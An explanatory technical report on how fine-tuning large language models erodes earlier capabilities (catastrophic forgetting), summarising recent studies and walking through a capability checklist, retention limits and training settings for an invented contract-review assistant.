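# Keeping general capabilities when a language model is adapted, and validating the result for deployment

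## How adaptation can make a deployed model less reliable

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of general text, then trains it again to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Organisations that want a model for legal research, clinical notes or their own paperwork usually take a general model and train it further on material from their field, rather than build one from scratch. This adaptation usually raises scores on the new task, but it can also make the model worse at things it already did well, which researchers call forgetting. Retention is how much of its earlier abilities and behaviour the adapted model keeps.

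The base model is the model just before adaptation. It has usually already had post-training, which is all the training that follows the initial pass over general text. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting after legal and medical training, starting only from models that already followed instructions, as is common in practice. An organisation's further training puts at risk both the model's knowledge of facts and its habits, such as answering at a sensible length, keeping to a requested format, and asking when something is missing.

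### What each training method changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it applies to its input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

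L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and p for the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example. The loss is near zero when the model would have written the example almost word for word, and it grows with every token to which the model gave a low probability. It draws no line between the content of an answer and its form. If the examples are short, in English and free of headings, the model learns to be short, English and free of headings too. Thede and colleagues call the same method instruction fine-tuning.

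Continual pre-training uses a large body of domain text, such as court judgments or journal articles, instead of prompts with example answers. The model learns to predict the next token, as in its first training, and every token counts towards the loss. This is a good way to teach vocabulary and background knowledge. But such text usually contains few conversations and no calls to software tools, so the model gets little or no practice in either while its weights change.

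Preference optimisation, here in the widely used form DPO (direct preference optimisation), needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p(y⁺ | x; θ₀) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p(y⁻ | x; θ₀) ) ] )

where θ₀ is a frozen copy of the base model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls as the model moves towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, measured from where the base model stood. Thede and colleagues found that DPO disturbed earlier abilities much less than SFT did, even on matched data, and they credit the frozen copy with holding the model back. The copy enters the loss only on the prompts in the preference data, however.

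LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A trainer can combine it with any of these losses. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin matrices with about 131,000 weights between them and adds their product to the original. The model computes with the sum, so its old behaviour can change even though the original weights are frozen. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the drops in earlier abilities are still a serious problem.

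### Why new training alters old behaviour

McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment. A small network learned the 17 addition facts involving the number one, then was trained on the 17 involving two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, and to zero after 15. French attributes the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

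Training on a new task can make a model worse at its earlier tasks because both use the same weights. One training step changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and ∇L_new is the gradient, the direction in which the new-task loss rises fastest. If L_old is the loss on the earlier tasks, a small step changes it by about −η(∇L_old · ∇L_new). The earlier tasks therefore improve if the two gradients point roughly the same way and get worse if they point in opposed directions. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term for the earlier tasks in its loss, so it never computes ∇L_old and does nothing to avoid steps that raise L_old.

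*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the rise in old-task loss from one training step to the next. Under smoothness assumptions, the paper proves an upper bound on forgetting whose leading term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data. The bound is therefore highest for unfamiliar material, on which the loss is high, but the actual forgetting in a given step may be far below it.

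Supplying the missing term can greatly reduce forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a toy language model of two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With the usual loss, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. When they also trained the model on examples of the earlier tasks sampled from the model itself, the forgetting disappeared. They conclude that learning does not require forgetting, provided the model has spare capacity. A six-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had too little, and could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English.

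Other studies examine which parts of the model are damaged. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different groups of weights in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced the forgetting mostly to the output weights of tokens that are rare in the new data. A corpus of English contracts, for example, has few Spanish words and no markers that open or close a tool call. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, on a three-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. The model learned faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities.

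The form of the new data matters as well as its vocabulary. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three models, each on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the base models' usual answers. On four tests that required a written answer, scores fell by 35 points on average. Scores changed by no more than three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that was scored by the probability the models gave each option. The proposed explanation is that the models learned to give short, direct answers, which made them follow instructions less well and cut their reasoning short but left most of their knowledge intact.

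A lower score need not mean that the model has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored an ability. This helps whoever has to repair the model, but until it is repaired, users get the same wrong answers as they would if the ability had been erased.

### From a lost ability to a failure in service

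A product with a narrow purpose still needs broad abilities. For example, an assistant that searches case law for paralegals has to understand questions in whatever language they arrive, follow the operator's standing instructions, call the search tool with the correct syntax, and return citations in a format that the next program can read. It should also refuse dangerous requests, a behaviour that even harmless training data can weaken. A training set of legal questions and answers may not exercise any of these abilities.

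An adapted model can be unreliable because of a fault as small as a missing tag in its tool calls. *QuantCode Model* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model after continual pre-training for algorithmic trading code. In deployment checks, its tool calls often lacked the closing tag, and SFT on trading strategies did not fix this. The project's own benchmark could not detect the fault because it extracts code from free text and does not test tool calls in the serving software's syntax. A model could therefore improve on the benchmark while becoming unusable in the product.

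A fine-tuned model can also fail by calling a tool when it should decline. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) analyzed 272 failures and found that about half came from prompts for which no available function was suitable. The model called one anyway, typically the function closest in topic, with invented values for whatever the user had left out. Its training data had no requests that were related to a tool's subject but didn't match its purpose, so in training a related request had always led to a call. In an extreme case from *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), the Goedel Prover model complied with the tool-calling format 0% of the time after heavy fine-tuning on formal mathematics. A hundred example sessions brought its general function calling back to 94% of the base model's level.

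How much such losses matter depends on who meets them and how often. Two invented examples, with figures chosen for illustration, show the arithmetic.

In illustration (a), 8% of the requests to a service are in a language other than English. Adaptation lowers accuracy on those requests from 85% to 71% and leaves accuracy on English requests unchanged. Overall, this adds about 1.1 failures per 100 requests (0.08 × 14), which a team could easily mistake for noise. But for users who write in the other language, the failure rate nearly doubles, from 15% to 29%. If the adaptation also raised English accuracy by two percentage points, the overall score would rise by about 0.7 points, and the release would look like an improvement.

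A drop from 85% to 71%, which is 14 percentage points or 16.5% in relative terms, is realistic. Thede and colleagues report that the multilingual robustness of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 16.4% in relative terms after legal training, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4%.

Illustration (b) concerns an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. The task has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes about 90% of its tasks (0.99¹⁰). If adaptation lowers the rate to 97% per step, it completes about 74%. A drop of two percentage points per step, which a short test might miss, raises the share of failed tasks from about 10% to 26%.

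Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops below one half. For a success rate of p per step, the answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up, which gives 69 steps at 99% but only 23 at 97%. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues found that the rate was not constant for many models, because mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

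Real workflows can also do better than the formula predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of 20 dependent subtasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the chains would pass, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap arises because the grading checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps on which the end depends. Also, within a session, a model that completes the early subtasks in an environment usually completes the later ones. Illustration (b) is therefore a guide to how steeply small losses can add up, but an organisation has to run its own workflow from end to end to learn its actual success rate. In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent had done the work correctly but then returned an answer that the checker rejected, nearly always in one of two test environments.

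### Task gain, retention and fitness for use

Adapting a model raises three separate questions: whether it learned the new task, whether it kept its earlier abilities, and whether the whole system is fit for its use. People often mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measures the first two separately. Task gain is accuracy on the new task after training minus accuracy before it. The retention figure is the same difference for average accuracy over a set of earlier abilities, and a negative value means a net loss.

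A model can score well on its new task after losing much of what it could do before. One of their runs trained a model first on chemistry questions and then on tool use. Its final tool-use accuracy of 64.26% would have looked like a success, but the model had lost most of the chemistry and some of its general ability. Prashant and colleagues taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about fictional authors. Accuracy on those facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but the MMLU score fell by 19.6 points. High retention can also be misleading, because a model that has barely changed will keep almost all its earlier abilities but will have learned almost nothing.

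Fitness for use depends on the whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools, the programs that read its output and the people who check it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, takes its definitions from international standards. It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Neither definition requires a comparison with a base model. If a service can tolerate 5% errors in Spanish and the base model made 15%, an adapted model that perfectly retains the base model's Spanish ability still makes too many errors for that service.

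A model with good retention scores can also behave unreliably, because most of these scores are averages of accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They measure reliability by consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the input or surroundings, predictability of failure, and severity of the resulting harm. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a failure rate depends on the task sample, the running environment and the judge, and that teams should report it with a versioned description of how they measured it. A rate measured last quarter with a different prompt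 and an older search tool may no longer describe the system, even if the weights are the same.

Retention is still useful evidence. If the base model served its users well and the adapted model matches it on the abilities the service uses, there is less to worry about. But not every loss counts against a release. Users of a contract-review tool probably won't notice if it writes worse sonnets than its base model, but weaker Portuguese matters if they send it contracts in Portuguese.

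## Listing the capabilities a deployment depends on

Before training starts, a project team should write down which of the base model's abilities the finished product will need. The team uses this retention list to choose training data and tests, and to decide how large a drop would stop a release. The list should come first because almost any adapted model looks good on some set of tests, and a team that chooses its tests after seeing the scores may well choose that set.

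Official guidance also puts this step first. According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the work of a network of nine countries and the European Union, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they develop or run a test. They should also state what they leave out, and measure the parts of a compound ability separately. NIST, the US standards institute, is drafting similar guidance for organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. This guidance also begins with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks.

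### A checklist of capabilities

The CapTrack framework of Thede and colleagues is a useful checklist because it covers much more than knowledge. Nine of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting in their comparison tested factual knowledge, but none tested tool use, long inputs, citation or consistency over several turns of conversation.

CapTrack sorts capabilities into three groups: what a model can do when prompted ideally (CAN), what it does by default (WILL), and how reliably it follows instructions and keeps to formats (HOW). A model that summarises leases might be unable to find the break clause at all (a CAN failure), find it when asked but leave it out of the summary (WILL), or include it in a file that the next program cannot open (HOW). The distinction helps in choosing a fix, because a standing instruction to mention break clauses may correct the omission but won't help a model that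 cannot find them.

The everyday failures in this table are invented.

| Capability | How CapTrack tests it | An everyday failure |
|---|---|---|
| **CAN** | | |
| Knowledge and skills | Facts, mathematics, short programs | A payroll assistant works out overtime wrongly |
| Reasoning | Hard problems, with a check on each step | A benefits checker contradicts its own earlier step |
| Reading supplied text | Questions about a passage | A user pastes in a one-year warranty and the model answers "two years" |
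| Faithfulness | Share of claims that the source supports | Meeting notes record a decision that nobody took |
| Robustness to rewording | Reworded versions of standard questions | "Can I return this?" gets the right answer and "May I send it back?" the wrong one |
| Robustness to a change of subject | Common-sense questions | A model trained on clinical notes misreads a question about parking |
| Languages | Mathematics and reading questions in languages from Arabic to Thai | A Thai customer gets worse answers than an English one |
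| **WILL** | | |
| Willingness to answer | Refusals of harmless, harmful and incomplete requests | A user forgets the attachment and gets a refusal instead of a reminder |
| Helpfulness and scope | Key points covered, unsupported extras added | A summary of a medicine leaflet omits the side effects |
| Style | Length, hedging, formatting | Assembly instructions arrive as one dense paragraph |
| **HOW** | | |
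| Following instructions | Share of answers that meet every constraint | The operator asks for 100 words and the model writes 300 |
| Output format | Valid structured output with all required fields | A missing bracket keeps an invoice out of the accounts |
| Tool use | Right tool, right arguments | The model searches last year's calendar |
| Consistency over turns | Second answers that respect the first exchange | A user who said she was vegetarian gets a chicken recipe |
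| Long inputs | Questions about very long documents | The answer misses an exception on page 60 |
| Citation | Correct form and correct source | A tidy reference leads to a paragraph about something else |

Thede and colleagues built many of these tests by altering existing benchmarks, and a team can do the same with its own documents. To test output format, they took ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions and required the answers in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. To test coverage, they had a judge model (a language model that grades answers) break a reference answer into separate claims and check whether the new answer contained each one. To test how a model handles incomplete requests, they took long prompts with the question at the end and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question.

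That last test shows why a team should check how a score is calculated. A good reply to a prompt with no question would point out that the question is missing. But the judge sorts replies into attempts and refusals, so a team cannot tell from the score whether the model asked for the question or guessed at it. A product that depends on the model asking needs a stricter test.

### What happened in legal and medical training

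Thede and colleagues applied the framework to seven models: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and about 80 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They adapted each separately to law and to medicine. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. The DPO data had 126,000 preference examples, 40% of them from the domain. They made a single pass over the data for each method, and trained some models with SFT followed by DPO.

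They then ran 28 benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, three times on each model. Of the 52 metrics, 14 relied on a judge model. When the researchers repeated the scoring with other judges, the measured changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, which is small compared with most of the losses below.

The study reports each result as a relative change from the base model and sorts the changes into five bands:

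- none: a loss of less than 1%
- minor: 1% to 5%
- moderate: 5% to 10%
- major: 10% to 20%
- catastrophic: more than 20%

The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.4% of its multilingual robustness in legal training, but it gained slightly on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. A team that ran only those two benchmarks would have seen no forgetting. The model's score on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, changed by less than 1% with SFT, DPO or both, though Thede and colleagues point out that public benchmarks may only partly reflect what the training was for.

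Multilingual ability declined most among the CAN capabilities. The loss reached 29.4% for Llama after SFT and about 9% in some cases after DPO, though Gemma was largely unaffected. Other capabilities followed different patterns, as these averages for each family after legal SFT show.

| Capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | stable | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Responding to incomplete requests | little change | −17.5% | −54.9% |
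| Coverage of key points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

Consistency over several turns fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Citation performance fell by between 4.6% and 8.2% in all three families. The models still cited in the correct form, but more of their citations pointed to the wrong source, which matters for legal work and is easy to miss when glancing at the references. Tool use fell by 7.2% for Llama, mostly on a harder test with several turns, while single calls stayed fairly stable. Faithfulness and reading of supplied text fell only slightly in every family, and the handling of long inputs barely changed.

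DPO after SFT recovered some of the lost performance. Llama's instruction following went from 13.5% below the base model to 1.7% below, and its coverage went from 14.1% below to 4.8% above. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score may not mean that the model's behaviour has recovered, because a model can raise some scores by padding its answers, so a team should read a sample of the answers behind any score that recovers.

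Larger models did not consistently keep more of their capabilities than smaller ones. The main exception was citation, where smaller models lost more. Model family mattered more than size, but no family was stable across all capabilities. Qwen held up best overall but still lost much of its multilingual ability. A team therefore can't drop a capability from its list just because the model is large or has a good reputation.

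Different kinds of training can also damage different abilities. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source models trained by reinforcement learning to reason better had become worse at perception and faithfulness, whereas faithfulness hardly changed in the legal and medical study. *Thomson* (2026) reports that a commercial legal model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 54.0 to 48.3, while most of its other scores held or rose. Published results can suggest which abilities to test first, but they cannot show that an untested ability is intact.

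### Reading the severity bands

The bands describe the size of a change, but whether the change is harmful depends on the product. Thede and colleagues give the example of shorter answers, which may disappoint people who want a conversation but suit a field that prefers concise, standard replies. A model that refuses incomplete requests more often can be annoying to explore with, but the refusals can also reflect a more cautious default. In many cases, models whose default behaviour had changed a great deal still performed well on the CAN tests, so they had kept the ability and a suitable prompt could bring it out.

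Relative change also makes strong models look more stable than weak ones. A drop of five percentage points is a 25% relative drop for a model that starts at 20%, but only 5.1% for one that starts at 98%. Yet the second model now makes seven errors in 100 answers instead of two, which its users may notice more. It is safer to set the limits in a retention list in percentage points and write the base model's score beside them.

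The word "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning in this literature. Joshi and colleagues use it for an average drop of more than 12 percentage points across their tests of earlier abilities, and they call a drop of more than 2 points mild.

### Written answers and multiple choice

Forgetting can show up more clearly on tests where the model writes its answer than on tests where it chooses between fixed options. Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test after training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry, tool use and bar-exam questions, with SFT and with a method that trains on the model's own output. In the written tests, the model produced programs, mathematical solutions, replies to instructions and responses to harmful requests. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests.

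The gap also appeared when the learning rate and batch size were chosen for the best sum of task gain and retention. The next table shows scores before and after SFT on bar-exam questions at those settings. Accuracy on the bar exam rose from 49.7% to 73.0%.

| Test | Form | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | options | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | options | 62.0 | 60.9 |
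| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | options | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | options | 47.9 | 39.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | written | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| MBPP and HumanEval (programming) | written | 60.1 | 45.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | written | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| WildJailbreak (resisting manipulation) | written | 21.5 | 10.7 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | written | 77.2 | 65.2 |

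Scores fell by an average of 16 points on the written tests and 2.4 on the fixed-option tests, where nearly all of the drop was on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers repeated the training on a 14-billion-parameter model, its programming score rose by seven points, while its mathematics score fell by almost 20.

The two groups also test different abilities, so the comparison doesn't prove that the form of the test caused the gap. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms to separate lost knowledge from difficulty in expressing it. Still, *InstructReplay* found a similar split after training on very short answers. A plausible reason is that many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the model never has to begin an answer, reason to the end or stop in the right place.

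Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer a possible explanation of how a model can stop producing something it can still interpret. They trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, like synonyms. Then they continued training on sequences that used only half of the synonyms. The omitted synonyms soon fell from about half of the models' output to almost zero. But when an omitted synonym appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the remaining ones, and this ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

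The time until the models stopped producing the deleted forms was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until they stopped understanding them was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. A model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one of them behaved similarly. The models were small and the experiments did not compare test formats, but the results fit the idea that a model loses its ability to write before it loses its knowledge.

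Multiple-choice tests can reveal losses that written tests miss. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, examined a project that adapted a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach computer science in Chinese. The overlap between the model's written answers and the reference answers rose from 0.292 for the base model to 0.506 for the deployed version. But accuracy on 1,359 multiple-choice questions about computing fell from 70.9% to 67.9%, and on computer networks it fell by more than ten percentage points. Answers scored higher on the written test if they sounded like the training textbook, which the model had learned to imitate. The project later trained a version that kept its knowledge, but the team rejected it because a judge model scored the two versions' written answers as an exact tie.

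These results conflict less than they seem to, because the written tests that fell sharply in Joshi and colleagues' work covered abilities outside the new training, while the one that rose in the Chinese project covered the new task itself. A written test is good at detecting forgetting when the training did not teach the style that scores well on it.

Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) points out, so a drop in score can understate the loss of knowledge. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses among four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, it will score k + (1 − k)/4. When k falls 20 points, from 80% to 60%, the score falls only 15 points, from 85% to 70%.

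### Choosing the tests

The main test for each ability on the list should have the model produce the same kind of output it will produce once deployed. If the product returns a paragraph with citations, the test should require one too. NAAIMES likewise advises evaluators to check whether the form of the test items reflects the intended use. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge is worth adding because it takes little effort to run and can expose the kind of loss that the Chinese project missed, but it should not replace tests of the other abilities on the list.

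The retention list should name the scoring rule as well as the benchmark, because the same benchmark can be scored in different ways. Multiple-choice questions can be scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, or by having the model write its answer and extracting the chosen letter. Thede and colleagues used the second method, which gives the model more ways to fail. On IFEval, they count an answer only if it follows every instruction, while Joshi and colleagues count each instruction separately.

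Ease of grading can distort the choice of capabilities to list. NAAIMES warns that automating grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score, and it recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. A contracts team might find it easy to count valid JSON files and hard to grade whether a risk summary would mislead a lawyer, but the second test is probably more important.

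How many tests a team needs depends on what it will use them for. Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine tests (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest) were enough to pick the same training settings as the full set. This held for both training methods and on two tasks that they had not used to choose the three. Scores on most of their tests rose and fell together. Thede and colleagues, however, found that changes in different capabilities were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.21 in absolute value. Models with almost no average change often had substantial losses in particular areas.

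The difference probably comes from what each team varied. Joshi and colleagues compared many training runs of one model on one task, where a high learning rate tends to damage everything at once. Thede and colleagues compared different models, fields and training methods, and also tested style, citation and tool use. A small set of tests is therefore sensible for comparing settings during training, but deciding whether to release the model requires a test for every item on the list.

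### A worked list for a contract-review assistant

In this invented example, a company wants an assistant to review its supplier contracts. The assistant will read 500 contracts a month, 60 in Portuguese and the rest in English. It will flag risky clauses, search the company's negotiation guide, send its findings to a database as JSON, and answer follow-up questions from lawyers. The team plans SFT on several thousand past reviews, all in English and most one or two sentences long. The reviews contain no Portuguese, tool calls or conversation, so the model's abilities in those areas need particular attention.

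For the main task, the team can use measures from *ContractEval* (2025), a benchmark that covers 41 categories of legal risk in commercial contracts. It scores whether the model finds the right clause, how closely the quoted text overlaps with the correct passage, and how often the model wrongly reports that there is no related clause. A model trained on short answers could easily make that last error, and a lawyer who trusts it would not look for the clause.

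The limits below are drops in percentage points from the base model's score. For errors, the limit is the largest acceptable rise.

| Capability | Why it matters here | Test | Largest acceptable drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clauses in English | It is the main job | The three *ContractEval* measures on the company's own contracts | 0 |
| Finding clauses in Portuguese | 60 contracts a month | The same questions on past Portuguese contracts | 3 |
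| Faithfulness | Lawyers act on the summaries | Check each claim in a summary against the contract | 1 |
| Coverage of risks | An omitted risk looks like no risk | Compare with a lawyer's list of key points | 2 |
| Noticing missing documents | Suppliers often forget annexes | Remove an annex; the model must name it | 3 |
| Following standing instructions | Some topics must go to a specialist | Share of answers that obey every instruction | 2 |
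| JSON output | The database rejects invalid files | Share of files that load with every field filled | 0.5 |
| Searching the guide | Company policy overrides general advice | Full sessions, including requests that need no search | 1 |
| Consistency over turns | Lawyers state assumptions once | Set an assumption, then test it three questions later | 3 |
| Long contracts | Exceptions often sit in late schedules | Questions whose answer depends on a late page | 2 |
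| Citation | Lawyers jump to the clause cited | Score the form and the clause number separately | 1 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Staff can type anything | Written replies to harmful prompts | 0 |
| General knowledge | It may reveal damage elsewhere | Multiple-choice test | 2 |

Each limit should be based on the consequences of an error. The Portuguese contracts contain about ten risky clauses each, or 600 a month, so each percentage point added to the miss rate means six more missed clauses a month. The base model misses 8%, or 48 a month. If the lawyers who do the second review have time to catch 18 more, the limit is three points. The limit for JSON is much tighter because someone has to repair rejected files by hand. It is useful only if the test has enough items to detect a change of half a point.

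Together, these limits form the project's forgetting budget, the largest loss the team will accept, which it sets before training. A single limit on the average loss would be weaker because, with 13 tests, a two-point limit would let the score for one ability fall by 26 points if the others held steady.

A strict limit on forgetting can also reduce what the model learns. When Joshi and colleagues allowed an average loss of no more than two points on earlier abilities, the best SFT run gained 7.3 points on the bar exam. The run with the best sum of gain and retention gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Protecting abilities that nobody will use can therefore make the product worse at its job, so the team should also record which abilities it is willing to lose.

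For this assistant, the team sets no limit on losses in programming, advanced mathematics or creative writing. It accepts plainer and shorter answers, as long as coverage of the key points stays within its limit. That condition matters because in the CapTrack results for Llama and Gemma, answers became shorter and covered fewer key points. The team also accepts losing French and German. Lawyers will sometimes upload contracts in those languages, so the product has to recognise those contracts and pass them to a person.

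## Training so that earlier capabilities survive

Once a team has its retention list and limits, it can decide how to train. It can leave the weights alone, change them only slightly, mix old training material with the new, restrict which weights can change, or have the model learn from its own output. Each option requires extra computation or effort, or limits how much the model learns.

### Whether to change the weights at all

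Prompting and retrieval adapt a model without changing its weights, so the model keeps everything it learned in training. Prompting puts instructions and a few worked examples into the model's input. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the input. A team can undo either by editing a file. However, longer inputs make each request slower and more expensive, and a search that returns the wrong passage usually leads to a wrong answer. A long prompt can also disturb other behaviour, so the team should still run the tests on its list.

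Teaching a model facts is a weak reason to train it. When Prashant and colleagues taught a model facts about fictional authors, its general knowledge declined and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell by 13.9 points. It also became 9.8 points worse at telling an invented answer from a correct one, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. They compared ten ways of training but no retrieval system, so the results show the harm from storing facts in the weights but don't prove that retrieval would have done better. Facts also go out of date, so the contract-review company in the earlier example should keep its negotiation guide in the search tool, where an edit takes effect at once.

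Training makes more sense when the product needs a skill or style of answering that is hard to describe in a prompt. Even then, the base model may already be close. Thede and colleagues trained seven models with legal SFT, and the LegalBench scores of five changed by no more than about 1.5% in relative terms. A judge model also made blind comparisons between each adapted model's answers and its base model's on medical questions from the public. The SFT models won only 9% to 42% of these comparisons. The DPO models won 69% to 89%, though the DPO training data included preferences about medical advice. An adapted model should therefore have to beat its base model when the base model is given the best prompt the team can write.

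### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 2,674 chemistry questions, 4,046 tool-use examples and 1,501 bar-exam questions with explanations. For each task they tried all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples averaged for each update of the weights), with two passes over the data.

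Training settings that taught the new task about equally well differed greatly in how much they preserved earlier abilities. A learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ with batches of 64 gave a tool-use score of 67.35%. A rate of 1×10⁻⁵ with batches of 16 gave a score 1.03 points lower, a difference of one item on the 97-item test, but the average score on six earlier abilities was 9.27 points higher. The instruction-following score fell from 73.3% before training to 40.1% with the first settings and 69.9% with the second.

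When the new task was chemistry, a team that looked only at new-task scores would have picked a setting that gained 2.2 points more on chemistry than the best-balanced setting but lost 7.1 points more on earlier abilities.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) explain part of the effect in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss, where they fit the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

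To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured the model at points between the old and new weights of each update. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell more slowly as the distance grew. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short step lowers the loss by 1 unit and causes 1 unit of rotation, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.6 units and causes 2 units of rotation. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes eight short steps, with 8 units of rotation, or five long steps, with 10.

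Most of the rotation happened early in training, which agrees with Joshi and colleagues' finding that severe forgetting starts early, so stopping sooner does not prevent it.

A lower learning rate makes training take longer, or reduces the gain if training time is fixed. Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and that below a certain rate the extra steps gave no further protection against forgetting. When Joshi and colleagues added a third pass at a low rate, the model still learned less than it did in two passes at a higher rate. Smaller batches helped, probably because they allow more updates in the same number of passes. At moderate learning rates, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without causing more forgetting.

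Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, also recommend trying a small learning rate first. They report comparable performance in the target domain with much less damage to general capabilities, but none of the methods they tested removed the trade-off completely.

A small learning rate can lower accuracy on the new task when the model has a lot to learn. Prashant and colleagues used the largest rate that kept average forgetting below two points on validation data. At that rate, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 65.8% on the fictional authors, compared with 83.5% for SFT tuned to the new task alone. The gap was smaller on chemistry questions from the same source as Joshi and colleagues' set, at 56.7% compared with 62.5%.

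Pre-training also affects how much a model forgets when it is later adapted. Rofin and colleagues trace some forgetting to sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves around the model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which makes the model sharper and easier to damage later. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that models trained without this decay were in flatter regions of the loss and adapted better.

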